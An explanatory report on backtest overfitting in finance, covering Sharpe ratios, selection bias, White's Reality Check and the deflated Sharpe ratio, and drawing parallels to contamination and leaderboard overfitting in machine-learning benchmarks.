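# Backtest overfitting in finance and what it shows about machine-learning benchmarks

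## How backtests and benchmarks work, and three ways they mislead

Backtest overfitting happens when someone adjusts or chooses a trading strategy until it performs well on past market data, but only because it fits chance patterns that will not recur. Finance researchers have studied the problem for decades and developed statistical corrections for it. Machine-learning researchers face a similar problem. They rank models by their scores on shared sets of test questions, try many models on the same questions, and, like finance researchers, tend to publish the best performers. Whether finance's corrections can help them depends on how similar the two kinds of test are, so this section first explains how each works.

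### Backtests and the Sharpe ratio

A backtest is a simulation of how a trading strategy would have performed on past market data. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) gives a popular example, the "crossing moving averages" rule. Under this rule, a trader owns a stock on any day when its average price over the last *m* days is above its average over the last *n* days, where *m* is smaller than *n*. A computer can run this rule through ten years of prices in a moment and add up the profits and losses.

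The rule doesn't specify *m* and *n*, though, and the obvious way to choose them is to run the backtest for every pair and keep the pair that performs best. The ten years of prices are then in-sample data, meaning data used to design or choose the strategy. Out-of-sample data is data not used for either purpose. Bailey and colleagues call a backtest realistic when the strategy's performance is consistent across the two.

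Investors usually compare strategies by their Sharpe ratio rather than by raw profit, which anyone can increase by borrowing money and taking bigger risks. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above the risk-free rate (what a government note pays) divided by the standard deviation of that return (how much it varies from one period to the next). If a strategy earns an average of 0.5% a month above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 2%, its monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25.

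People normally quote the ratio per year. Over twelve months the average return grows twelvefold, but the standard deviation grows only by a factor of the square root of twelve, about 3.46, because good and bad months partly cancel. The ratio therefore grows by a factor of 12 / 3.46, also about 3.46, which gives the strategy an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.87. A strategy with a true annual ratio of 1 does worse than the risk-free asset in about one year out of six.

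The square-root shortcut assumes that one month's return doesn't help predict the next month's. This assumption often fails for hedge funds, and *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* (Lo, 2002) found that the shortcut can overstate a fund's annual Sharpe ratio by up to 65%.

### Benchmarks, holdouts and leaderboards

A benchmark is a standard test for machine-learning models. Its builders split a collection of examples into a training set and a test set, also called a holdout. Developers may use the training set however they like, but they keep the test set out of training so they can use it to estimate how a model will perform on new examples. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test questions the model answers correctly. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by score. One well-known benchmark, MMLU, consists of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions.

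In statistical theory, the holdout set should be kept locked away. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that practitioners instead put their test sets on the internet, where popular ones get millions of downloads and evaluations.

The parts of the two procedures match up fairly well:

| | Finance | Machine learning |
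|---|---|---|
| What people test | a trading strategy | a model |
| What they test it on | past prices | test questions |
| The score | Sharpe ratio | accuracy, or a similar measure |
| One trial | one strategy or parameter setting, scored once | one model variant or configuration, scored once |
| What the score should predict | profit in live trading | performance in deployment |

A trial counts as a trial whether or not anyone reports it. Most of the trouble comes from the ones nobody reports.

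### How much of a score is luck

Any score from a limited amount of data is partly luck. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on one sample and the true value. If a model would answer 80% of all questions of a certain kind correctly, its score on a test of 100 such questions has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so a result of 76% or 84% would be unsurprising. On a test as long as MMLU, the standard error is about a third of a point.

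Backtests are much noisier than that. For a strategy with no merit, the standard error of the annual Sharpe ratio is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years of data. With one year of data, it is about 1, so a worthless strategy has about a one-in-six chance of showing a Sharpe ratio above 1. Four years of data only reduce the standard error to about 0.5.

To judge whether a result is more than luck, analysts use the t-statistic, which is the result divided by its standard error. The earlier strategy returned an average of 0.5% a month with a standard deviation of 2%. With 64 months of returns, the standard error of the average is 2% divided by the square root of 64, or 0.25%, so the t-statistic is 2. Harvey and Liu (2015) note in *Backtesting* that the t-statistic equals the Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of periods (0.25 × 8), so for a fixed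 length of history a higher Sharpe ratio always means a higher t-statistic.

A strategy whose true average is zero would land at least that far from zero, in either direction, about 5% of the time. That 5% is the p-value, and by a common convention a result with a p-value of 5% or less is called "statistically significant". About five of every hundred worthless strategies will therefore pass, a false-positive rate of 5%. The probability that a strategy which passed is worthless also depends on how many worthless strategies were among those tested. People often mistake the p-value for that probability.

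### Selection bias

Selection bias, adaptive reuse and leakage can each make even a correctly calculated score a poor guide to performance on new data. In this report, "evaluation contamination" means any of the three.

Selection bias, also known as the winner's curse, is the amount by which the best observed score exceeds the winner's true performance. It arises whenever someone picks the best of several noisy scores, because the top scorer is usually both good and lucky, and the luck does not carry over to new data.

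An old swindle produces the effect without any forecasting skill. An adviser mails a market forecast to a long list of people, predicting a rise to half of them and a fall to the other half. A month later, the adviser drops everyone who got the wrong forecast and repeats the process with the rest. Bailey and colleagues show that if the adviser starts with 2ⁿ times *x* readers, *x* of them will have seen *n* correct forecasts in a row after *n* rounds. *Caveat investor*, in the Irish Times, gives the example of weekly forecasts sent to a list of 100,000 people, 97 of whom have received only correct forecasts after ten weeks.

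Those 97 people have seen the adviser make ten correct forecasts in a row. The chance of guessing all ten correctly is 1 in 1,024, far below the 5% threshold, so the adviser's record passes a significance test. Nobody forged the forecasts, and studying them more closely would not expose the trick. To see it, the recipients would need to know how many people were on the original list. In week eleven, about half of the 97 will receive a wrong forecast, just as they would if the adviser were flipping a coin.

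Bailey and colleagues suggest that investors can protect themselves by demanding a run of successes so long that the scheme would lose money. This defense works fairly well against letters but badly against backtests, because a computer can search through millions of strategies and each extra trial costs almost nothing.

They also call publishing a backtest without the number of trials "a similar kind of fraud". This seems harsh as a description of motives, and they acknowledge that most analysts sincerely believe in their results. Campbell Harvey, the finance professor who co-wrote *Backtesting*, told the newspaper that many academics and money managers practise a version of the scam unwittingly. An honest researcher who tries a thousand rules and shows a client the best one gives the client the same evidence as the adviser with the mailing list.

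Significance tests become unreliable for the same reason. Harvey and Liu describe a researcher who tries to explain some data with one variable, then tries a hundred. If all hundred are worthless, about five will still pass at the 5% level, and the chance that at least one passes is over 99%. With ten worthless variables, that chance is still 40%.

One simple fix, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With a hundred tests, a result needs an uncorrected p-value of 0.0005, or a t-statistic of about 3.5, to pass. A strategy with real but modest merit will therefore often fail.

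Harvey and Liu also calculate how much searching through many strategies weakens the evidence from a backtest. An annual Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over twenty years has a p-value of 0.0008 if only one strategy was tried. If it was the best of 200 independent strategies, the chance of getting a ratio at least that high by luck alone is about 15%. The evidence is then no stronger than a ratio of 0.32 from the only strategy tried.

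A rule with a 50-day average and a rule with a 51-day average will make almost the same trades, so they are far from independent, and trying both inflates the best score barely more than trying one. The effective number of trials is the number of independent trials that would inflate the best score as much as the correlated trials actually run. Corrections such as the deflated Sharpe ratio, which compares a strategy with the luckiest of *N* worthless ones, use this effective number as *N*.

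Reporting only the best of several random seeds is an unusually clean example of selection bias in machine learning. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices often involved in training a model, and no seed is inherently better than another. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compares correct procedures with deliberately flawed ones on 2,047 datasets, each a task of sorting cases into two classes. In one experiment, the flaw was to try ten seeds and report only the best result. The measure was AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

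Cherry-picking the seed raised AUC by 0.045 on average and inflated it on 92% of the datasets. Most of these datasets were small, with a median of about 1,900 rows, and the effect disappeared by 5,000 rows, as one would expect if it were caused by noise. Choosing among different model configurations by their test scores raised AUC by a similar 0.040, but a little of that gain remained even at 100,000 rows. Roth attributes the remainder to real differences between algorithms, so selection does find better models, though it also overstates how good they are.

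### Adaptive reuse

Researchers usually run a test, look at the score, change something and run the test again. Doing this repeatedly on one holdout, so that earlier scores shape each new trial, is called adaptive reuse. The adviser with the mailing list, by contrast, could have planned every letter in advance.

Data snooping, as Bailey and colleagues call it, is any use of the same data both to find a pattern and to test it. In finance it typically involves tinkering with a strategy. They describe a researcher who adds parameters to a trading system to remove recommendations she knows lost money. A holdout does not help if she keeps going back to it. *The Dangers of Backtesting*, a textbook section, says that after enough rounds of adjustment the test data has in effect become training data. It advises finishing the research before running any backtest, and using backtests to throw out bad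 strategies instead of improving them. This advice is sound but hard to follow, because a disappointing backtest makes people want to improve the strategy.

The same thing happens in machine learning when a competitor submits a model to a leaderboard, reads the score, changes the model and submits again. Developers also do this privately when they use the test score to tune a model's settings or decide when to stop training.

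Adaptivity, or using earlier scores to choose the next submission, can inflate a score far more than the same number of independent trials. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the leaderboard reports exact scores. An entrant who submits 1,001 sheets of random guesses and keeps the best can expect to score about 55%. A second entrant submits one random sheet, then changes one answer at a time and keeps each change that raises the score. After at most 1,001 submissions, this entrant has a perfect score without having learned anything about the subject. Because the number of trials is the same in both cases, a correction based only on that number would be about right for the first entrant but useless for the second.

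Real developers do nothing so crude, and the toy case is a worst case. How much damage ordinary reuse does is an empirical matter.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information from the test data, or from after the test date, reaches the strategy or model being tested. It can spoil the score even if only one trial is run. Suppose a backtest buys shares every 1 January in the companies with the best profits for the year just ended. The results would look superb, but nobody could have made those trades, because companies don't publish those profits until weeks later.

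Leakage can also come from the researcher's memory. Someone who remembers the crash of 2008 will design rules that would have survived it, even if the backtest excludes prices from that year. *The Dangers of Backtesting* concludes that no historical data is truly out-of-sample and that only live trading qualifies. Bailey and colleagues cite one pair of researchers, Leinweber and Sisk, who got around this by presenting a strategy at a conference and announcing that they would publish its results on data from the six months after the conference.

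Test questions most obviously reach a language model through its training data, since developers train on enormous quantities of web text and the questions are often on the web. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes: copies of the benchmark's own files, blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, practice sets that resemble the test, and deliberate inclusion by developers who want a higher score. Paraphrases and translations count too, and a search for exact copies will miss them. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare this to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and one with prior access to the answer key, whom an examiner cannot tell apart by score alone.

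Machine-learning researchers usually use "contamination" to mean only overlap between training and test data, and Angulo and colleagues observe that existing surveys generally define it this way. "Training-data contamination" is a clearer name for this narrow sense. Roth, by contrast, uses "leakage" too broadly, applying it even to the choice of a lucky seed.

Angulo and colleagues go beyond the narrow sense. One of their categories covers models that take a forecasting test after training on text that reports the outcome, which is the same mistake as using next month's profit figures in the backtest. Another covers models that find the answers during the test, for instance by searching the web. They argue that keeping the test set private prevents only the most direct kind of leak.

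Leakage also persists under the remedies that work against luck. A longer price history or a larger test set shrinks selection bias, and an accurate count of trials allows a correction for it. But a strategy or model that has access to the answers will score just as well with more test data, even if it is the only one tried.

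## Trading rules tested on a century of Dow Jones prices

Economists worried about selection bias in market forecasts well before computers made it easy to search for trading rules. Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1999), in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, trace the worry back to 1933, when Alfred Cowles used simulations to check whether the best of 24 financial forecasting services had beaten chance. They also quote Michael Jensen and George Bennington, who wrote in 1970 that with enough computer time they were sure they could find a trading rule that "works" on a table of random numbers, provided they could test the rule on the same table they had used to find it.

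### How little snooping it takes

Lo and MacKinlay (1989), in *Data-Snooping Biases in Tests of Financial Asset Pricing Models*, calculated how much data snooping distorts a common test of stock-pricing theories. Such a theory predicts the return each stock should earn given its risk, and a stock's "alpha" is the gap between its average return and that prediction. If the theory is right, every true alpha is zero and the estimated alphas differ from zero only by chance. To test this, researchers usually sort stocks into portfolios by some trait, such as company size, and check whether the portfolios' alphas differ from zero.

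But researchers often chose the trait because earlier studies of the same prices had found that it was correlated with alpha. If the theory is true and the trait explains just 1% of the variation in the estimated alphas, a test using 50 portfolios of 50 stocks each wrongly rejects the theory 67% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Averaging 50 stocks removes most of the noise, but it leaves the small part that is correlated with the trait, because stocks with similar values of the trait share it.

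Such a link can easily arise by chance. If a researcher tests 50 traits unrelated to alpha across 25 stocks, the best will explain about 20 percentage points more of the variation in alpha than an unrelated trait normally would. With 500 stocks, the excess falls to 1.1 points, which is still about the strength of the link in the previous example.

Lo and MacKinlay expect the bias to grow with the number of studies published on a dataset, because each study influences what the next one tests. Their solution is to choose a trait now, collect ten years of new data, and test the trait on that data. This would work, but few researchers want to wait that long.

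Leinweber (1995) made the point with a joke in *Stupid Data Miner Tricks*. He searched a United Nations database covering 140 countries for something that tracked the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and found that butter production in Bangladesh "explained" 75% of its variation over about ten years. Adding American butter and cheese raised this to 95%, and adding the sheep populations of both countries raised it to 99%.

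He then dropped the livestock data and used only the date. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass through any ten points, so his curve matched all ten year-end values from 1983 to 1992 exactly, but it forecast a value of minus 64,311 for the end of 1993.

Investors would dismiss a model based on Bangladeshi butter production. Leinweber worried that a model based on interest rates and economic growth could have equally good statistics and make no more sense, but sound much more plausible.

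### Twenty-six rules that all seemed to work

Technical trading rules determine when to buy and sell using only past prices and trading volumes. If markets are efficient even in the weakest sense, such rules shouldn't make unusual profits, because traders will already have acted on any useful information in the price history. *Simple Technical Trading Rules and the Stochastic Properties of Stock Returns* (Brock, Lakonishok and LeBaron, 1992) tested 26 of these rules on the Dow Jones Industrial Average from 1897 to 1986. Some were moving-average rules, and others were "trading range breaks", which call for buying when the price rises above its highest level over a set number of previous days. All 26 did better than holding cash.

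Brock and colleagues knew the risk, and wrote that "the dangers of data snooping are immense". They guarded against it better than most people who run backtests, by reporting every rule they tried, using 90 years of data and checking that the results held up in separate periods.

Reporting every rule tested doesn't account for the trials other people ran, though. As Sullivan and colleagues point out, investors may have tried thousands of rules over the century. The ones that happened to do well got into textbooks and the financial press, and people forgot the rest. A researcher who picks 26 well-known rules and reports all of them may still be starting from a list of past winners. Brock and colleagues also said they could not compute a single test covering all their rules, because the rules' results depended on one another.

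### White's Reality Check

The econometrician Halbert White supplied such a test in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (2000). Its null hypothesis is that the best rule tried is no better than a benchmark, such as holding cash. If *f*ₖ is the amount by which rule *k* beats the benchmark on a given day, and E(*f*ₖ) is its true long-run average, the null hypothesis is that the largest E(*f*ₖ) is zero or less.

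The question is then how good the best of these particular rules would look through luck alone. White's answer uses the bootstrap, a method that estimates how much a result could vary by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data already in hand:

1. Calculate each rule's average daily lead over the benchmark across all *n* days. Take the largest of these averages and multiply it by √*n*. Call the result *V*.
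2. Build an artificial history by drawing dates. Start on a random day, then usually move to the next day, but now and then jump to a new random day. Continue until the history has *n* days. Sullivan and colleagues jumped with probability 0.1, which gives blocks averaging ten days and so preserves short-run patterns in returns.
3. Calculate each rule's average lead over those dates, and subtract the average lead it had in the real history. The subtraction puts every rule on a par with the benchmark, so whatever remains is luck. Take the largest remainder and multiply it by √*n*.
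4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which the luckiest rule did better than *V*.

The method accounts for correlation between rules by using the same dates for every rule in each artificial history. Two rules that make identical trades have identical averages in every history, so adding the second doesn't change the result, and adding a rule that makes nearly identical trades changes it very little. The analyst therefore never has to estimate an effective number of trials.

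White tried the Reality Check on forecasts of the S&P 500 from 1991 to 1994. He took 29 technical indicators and built a model from every possible set of three, which made 3,654 models. The best one predicted the direction of the market correctly on 54.7% of days, against 50.8% for the benchmark. Its p-value was 0.0036 when treated as the only model tried, but 0.20 under the Reality Check. A Bonferroni correction would have multiplied 0.0036 by 3,654 to get about 13, which is capped at 1 and means no evidence at all. That correction is much too strict here because the models overlap so heavily.

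### What happened to 7,846 rules

Sullivan and colleagues used the Reality Check to reexamine the 26 Dow Jones rules. They tried to reconstruct the larger population from which those rules had come, and ended up with 7,846 rules in five families:

| Family | Basic idea | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Filter rules | buy after a rise of a set percentage from a low, sell after a similar fall from a high | 497 |
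| Moving averages | buy when the price, or a short-run average of it, is above a longer-run average | 2,049 |
| Support and resistance | buy when the price passes its recent maximum | 1,220 |
| Channel breakouts | buy when the price leaves a narrow band it has stayed within | 2,040 |
| On-balance volume | apply moving averages to a running total of trading volume | 2,040 |

They had ten more years of prices than Brock and colleagues, so they could also see how the rules did after 1986. As a further check they used S&P 500 futures, contracts that are cheap to trade and easy to bet against. These are the results for the rule with the highest average return in each case (with 500 artificial histories, the smallest p-value the method can distinguish from zero is 0.002):

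| Data | Best of | Return per year | Uncorrected p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones, 1897–1986 | 26 rules | 10.1% | below 0.002 | below 0.002 |
| Dow Jones, 1897–1986 | 7,846 rules | 18.7% | below 0.002 | below 0.002 |
| Dow Jones, 1987–1996 | 26 rules | 8.6% | 0.055 | 0.154 |
| Dow Jones, 1987–1996 | 7,846 rules | 14.4% | 0.004 | 0.341 |
| S&P 500 futures, 1984–1996 | 26 rules | 4.3% | 0.204 | 0.421 |
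| S&P 500 futures, 1984–1996 | 7,846 rules | 9.4% | 0.042 | 0.908 |

The original finding held for the first 90 years, when the best rule did far better than the best of 7,846 worthless rules would have done by luck. But the success did not continue over the next ten years. The best rule for 1897–1986, a five-day moving average, then returned 2.8% a year, with a p-value of 0.32 even without any correction.

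The best rule of the later decade was a different one. It made six trades in ten years and held the Dow about 95% of the time, while the index more than tripled. Its result is therefore unimpressive, since almost any strategy that held stocks in those years beat cash.

Sullivan and colleagues consider three explanations for why a rule that passed the Reality Check then stopped working. The first is that the later decade was unusual because it included the crash of October 1987, but leaving out 1987 did not change the conclusion. The second is that even 7,846 rules were too few. The third, which they think fits the facts well, is that the pattern was real but disappeared as computing and trading became cheaper. The Reality Check does not protect against that, because it only rules out luck in the period it covers.

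Traders also may not have been able to collect much of the earlier profit. The five-day rule traded about 63 times a year over the full century, and a cost of 0.27% per trade would have wiped out its gains. Sullivan and colleagues think costs were probably higher in the early years. The backtest also let the trader buy at the same closing price that triggered the signal. When they made the trader wait a day, the best rule's return over the century fell from 17.2% to 7.8% a year. That return was still statistically significant, but the best Sharpe ratio no longer was, with a corrected p-value of 0.26.

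In *The dangers of data-driven inference*, the same three economists examined calendar effects, such as unusual returns on particular weekdays or around holidays. Individual effects had extremely small p-values over a hundred years of data. The correction alone, which accounted for the full set of calendar rules that people could have searched, left none of them significant.

### Too many bad rules

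Step 3 of the Reality Check assumes that every rule performs exactly as well as the benchmark, even rules that are obviously much worse. White calls this the case "least favorable" to finding a rule that really beats the benchmark. The assumption is cautious, but it means adding bad rules to the list can make the test miss a good one.

Suppose one rule has a t-statistic of 3, which a worthless rule would reach about once in 740 tries. Now add 1,000 independent rules with equally variable returns, all of which lost a lot of money. Step 3 resets every rule to zero merit, and the luckiest of 1,001 such rules gets above 3 about 74% of the time. The good rule's p-value therefore rises from roughly 0.001 to 0.74. Someone could discredit a strategy this way by testing it alongside enough terrible ones.

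Peter Hansen's test for superior predictive ability, published in 2005, makes two changes. It divides each rule's average lead by its standard error, so that a rule can't set the maximum just by being volatile. It also no longer assumes that the worst rules match the benchmark. A rule whose average is far enough below the benchmark (about two standard errors, with ten years of daily data) keeps that poor average in the artificial histories and almost never sets the maximum. In the example, the p-value would return to about 0.001. In *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026) attribute the test's greater power to detect good rules to this second change, the re-centering.

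Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf addressed a different shortcoming in the same year. The Reality Check tests whether the best rule beats the benchmark, but an investor may want to know which others do too. Romano and Wolf's stepwise method first finds the score that the best of all the rules would exceed by luck only 5% of the time, and accepts every rule above it. It then removes those rules and repeats the calculation with the rest. The highest score produced by luck is usually lower in a smaller group, so the threshold falls and more rules may pass. The process stops when a round adds no new rules. The chance of accepting even one worthless rule stays at about 5% across the whole procedure.

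### Other people's trials

All three methods need the daily results of every rule tried, including rules that other people tried and abandoned. Sullivan and colleagues had no such record for the Dow. They took types of rule from old books and articles, and because few of those sources gave preferred settings, they chose a wide range of settings themselves. They left out rules that call for subjective judgment. Their set of 7,846 rules is therefore an educated guess at what traders had tried over the century.

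The corrected p-value is too small if the list omits rules that did no better than its best rule and behaved very differently from the rules it includes. Sullivan and colleagues thought it unlikely that they had missed many such rules. They may be right, but nobody can check, because traders don't keep records of the rules that failed.

Adaptive reuse is even harder to correct for. The bootstrap treats the list of rules as fixed, but a researcher who invents each rule after seeing how the last one did would have invented different rules if the prices had been different. The leaderboard entrant who changed one answer at a time would easily pass the Reality Check.

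White suggested a way for researchers to pool their trials without revealing their strategies. If they agree on the data, the benchmark and the random dates used to build the artificial histories, each researcher needs to pass on only the best score so far and the best score in each artificial history. The next researcher then updates those numbers. The deflated Sharpe ratio requires less information, mainly the number of trials and how widely their results varied.

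## Good strategies found in random prices, and the deflated Sharpe ratio

The case for the deflated Sharpe ratio is easiest to see in an experiment where no rule could possibly work.

Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 daily prices, about four years' worth, from random numbers, so past prices carried no information about future ones. They then searched for the best monthly trading rule. Each rule sets the business day of the month on which to enter the market, the number of days to hold, and the loss at which to exit early. Hedge funds look for seasonal patterns of this kind because large institutions trade on predictable dates, such as the end of the month.

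There were 8,800 rules, one for each combination of entry day, holding period, stop-loss level and direction (betting on a rise or a fall). The best one bought on the 11th business day and held for four days, with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.27. Its true Sharpe ratio was zero, but if it had been the only rule tried, it would have easily passed a significance test, with a p-value below 1%.

The same thing happens with almost any random series. *Online tools for demonstration of backtest overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2015) describes a website where visitors can repeat the search. In the site's standard example, the best rule has a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 on the first 1,152 days of random prices and −0.18 on the days that follow.

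### The best of N worthless strategies

With one year of data, the annual Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy has a standard error of about 1, so each backtest's Sharpe ratio is roughly a draw from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The highest Sharpe ratio among *N* independent backtests is the largest of *N* such draws. Its average value, B(N), is how good the best of *N* worthless strategies should look.

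A short argument shows that B(N) can't exceed √(2 ln N):

1. Let *m* be the largest of the *N* draws, and choose any positive number *t*. Since *m* is itself one of the draws, e^(tm) is no larger than the sum of e^(tx) over all the draws *x*.
2. For a standard normal draw, e^(tx) averages e^(t²/2). The average of e^(tm) is therefore at most N × e^(t²/2).
3. The exponential curve bends upward, so e^(t × B(N)) is no larger than the average of e^(tm). Taking logarithms gives B(N) ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2.
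4. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln N), and there it equals √(2 ln N).

None of these steps assumes that the draws are independent, so the bound also holds for correlated strategies.

For independent draws, Bailey and colleagues give a closer approximation. Write Φ for the standard normal distribution function, which converts a value into the probability of drawing something lower, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. Let *a* = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N). On average, one draw in *N* exceeds *a*. Let *b* be the further distance to the level that only one draw in *N* × e exceeds, where e is 2.718. In this region the chance of a draw exceeding *a* + *bx* is about e^(−x)/N, so the chance that all *N* draws stay below it is about (1 − e^(−x)/N)^N. For large *N* this approaches exp(−e^(−x)), which statisticians call the Gumbel distribution. Its mean is 0.577, so B(N) is about *a* + 0.577*b*, or:

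B(N) ≈ 0.423 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

With more than one year of data, the standard error shrinks, and the expected best shrinks in proportion. Over *y* years it is B(N)/√y.

| Independent worthless trials | Expected best annual Sharpe ratio, one year of data | Upper bound, one year | Expected best, 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 2.15 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 3.03 | 1.27 |
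| 1,000 | 3.26 | 3.72 | 1.63 |
| 8,800 | 3.83 | 4.26 | 1.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 5.26 | 2.44 |

The approximation is good. A blog post titled *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* simulated 100 worthless strategies 10,000 times, and the best in each run averaged 2.50, compared with 2.53 from the formula.

The expected best Sharpe ratio rises fastest over the first few trials. It goes from 0 with one trial to 1.57 with ten, but less than doubles between 100 trials and a million. A search can therefore overfit even a simple strategy. Bailey and colleagues point out that seven on-off settings give 128 combinations, enough for an expected best above 2.6 in a one-year backtest.

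### How long a backtest needs to be

The same formula gives a minimum backtest length. Suppose an investor is impressed by an annual Sharpe ratio of *S*. Setting the expected best, B(N)/√y, equal to *S* and solving for the number of years gives:

minimum length in years ≈ (B(N)/S)², which is always less than 2 ln N / S²

For a Sharpe ratio of 1, two years of data allow about 7 independent trials and five years allow 45. A search through 8,800 independent rules would need almost 15 years of data.

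With five years of data, the best of 45 worthless strategies has a Sharpe ratio of 1 on average. The chance that at least one of the 45 exceeds 1 is about 44%, and it takes about 235 trials to bring that chance to 95%. Bailey and colleagues therefore overstate the risk just past 45 trials when they write that anyone who tries more than 45 configurations is "almost guaranteed" to find a ratio of 1 by luck. A researcher who tries slightly fewer than 45 still has a good chance of being fooled, and Bailey and colleagues do say that the minimum length is a necessary condition but not a sufficient one.

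### When optimizing makes later results worse

When prices follow a random walk, an investor who picks the strategy with the best past results does no worse than one who picks at random. Bailey and colleagues simulated many worthless strategies, picked the one with the best Sharpe ratio in the first half of the data, and tracked it through the second half. Over many repetitions, the winners' first-half ratios ranged from 1.2 to 2.6, but their second-half ratios were scattered around zero.

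They then changed the simulation so that the winners tended to lose money afterward. In one version, they shifted each strategy's returns so that its average over the whole period was exactly zero. A strategy that gained 5% in the first half therefore had to lose 5% in the second, and the best performer in the first half had to be the worst in the second.

In the other, less artificial version, each strategy's cumulative profit drifts back toward a fixed level, closing 0.5% of the gap at each step, so half of any gain disappears within about 138 steps. Over the 500-step test period, the winner would lose about 92% of its earlier profit on average.

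The result depends entirely on the assumption that profits tend to reverse. Bailey and colleagues offer plausible reasons for this, such as too many funds crowding into one trade, or a bubble bursting. They also say that most hedge funds' results show serial correlation, meaning that one period's return helps predict the next. But a reversal requires negative correlation, and the overstated hedge-fund ratios that Lo found arise when good months tend to follow good months. The reversal in the simulation is also very hard to detect directly, because it implies a correlation of only −0.0025 between one step's return and the next.

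Bailey and colleagues conclude that when advisers don't control for overfitting, a good backtest "is an indicator of negative future results". Their simulations don't establish this for real markets, but they do show that an overfitted backtest is no evidence of good future returns, which is already a problem for investors paying fees.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

A minimum length only tells a researcher when to stop searching. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a way to judge a strategy after the search is over. It compares the winner's Sharpe ratio with the one that luck alone would be likely to produce:

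DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + ((kurt − 1)/4) × SR²) )

SR₀ = √V × B(N)

SR₀ is the expected best of *N* worthless trials, and everything else measures how far the winner is above or below it. The formula has six inputs:

| Input | Meaning | Effect of a higher value, for a strategy above SR₀ |
|---|---|---|
| SR | the winner's Sharpe ratio per period (per day, for daily returns) | raises the DSR |
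| T | the number of returns in the backtest | raises it |
| skew | skewness, which is negative if the largest surprises are losses | raises it |
| kurt | kurtosis, the frequency of extreme returns (3 for a normal distribution) | lowers it |
| N | the number of independent trials | lowers it |
| V | the variance of the trials' Sharpe ratios | lowers it |

The square root in the denominator corrects the standard error for the shape of the return distribution. Some strategies earn a little most months and occasionally lose a lot. A backtest that misses the large losses makes the average return look too high and the risk too low, and both errors inflate the Sharpe ratio. Negative skewness therefore increases the standard error, as do extreme returns in general.

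In the random-price example, the daily Sharpe ratio is 1.27/√252, or 0.080. Suppose the returns are normal, which makes the denominator almost exactly 1, and all the trials are worthless and independent, which makes V about 1/(T − 1). The winner's ratio is then 0.080 × √999, or 2.53 standard errors above zero. The threshold SR₀ is zero for a single trial, also 2.53 standard errors for 100 trials, and 3.83 for 8,800.

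| Independent trials | Threshold as an annual Sharpe ratio | DSR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.27 | 0.50 |
| 8,800 | 1.92 | 0.10 |

The same backtest is therefore excellent evidence if the researcher tried one rule, and no evidence at all if the researcher tried a hundred.

Like a p-value, the DSR does not account for how common good strategies are, so the blog post mentioned above is wrong to interpret a DSR of 0.90 as a 90% chance that a strategy will make money.

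*Detection of False Investment Strategies Using Unsupervised Learning Methods* (López de Prado and Lewis, 2018) treats a DSR above 0.95 as significant at the 5% level, but the rule is much stricter. With 100 independent trials, a DSR of 0.95 requires the winner to be about 4.2 standard errors above zero, which the best of 100 worthless strategies reaches only about 0.15% of the time. Even a one-sided Bonferroni correction would require only 3.3. The rule is stricter because the formula tests whether the winner's *true* Sharpe ratio is above the threshold, not just above zero. If the threshold is 1.27, a strategy with a true ratio of 1 isn't supposed to pass, even though it makes money.

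### Counting correlated trials

The value of 0.10 for 8,800 trials is too harsh, because many of the rules made nearly the same bets.

The effect is easy to calculate when every pair of trials has the same correlation, ρ. Each trial's luck then has one part shared with all the others and one part of its own. The shared part moves every score equally, so only the separate parts inflate the best score, and the expected best falls from B(N) to √(1 − ρ) × B(N). If ρ is 0.5, the best of 8,800 trials is about as inflated as the best of 170 independent ones. If ρ is 0.9, the equivalent number of independent trials is only five.

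The winning rule in the random-price search had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, which is the average best ratio from 100 independent trials. The 8,800 rules may therefore have behaved like about 100 independent ones. This estimate is imprecise because it comes from a single search, and anywhere from about 30 to 400 independent trials could easily have produced the same result.

Real searches are messier, with groups of similar strategies that differ from one another. López de Prado and Lewis estimate the effective number by sorting the trials into clusters and counting the clusters:

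1. Calculate the correlation ρ between the returns of each pair of trials, and convert it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Identical trials are at distance 0 and exact opposites at distance 1.
2. Compare each pair again by their distances to *all* the trials, so that two strategies count as close if they stand in a similar relation to everything else. This reduces noise.
3. Sort the trials into 2 clusters, then 3, and so on, using a standard algorithm (k-means) from several random starting points. Score each trial by how much closer it is to its own cluster than to the nearest other one. Keep the sorting with the highest average score relative to the spread of the scores.
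4. Sort the trials in the below-average clusters again, and keep the new version if it is better.
5. Combine each cluster into a single portfolio, giving the most weight to its steadiest strategies. The number of clusters is *N*, and the variance of the portfolios' Sharpe ratios is V.

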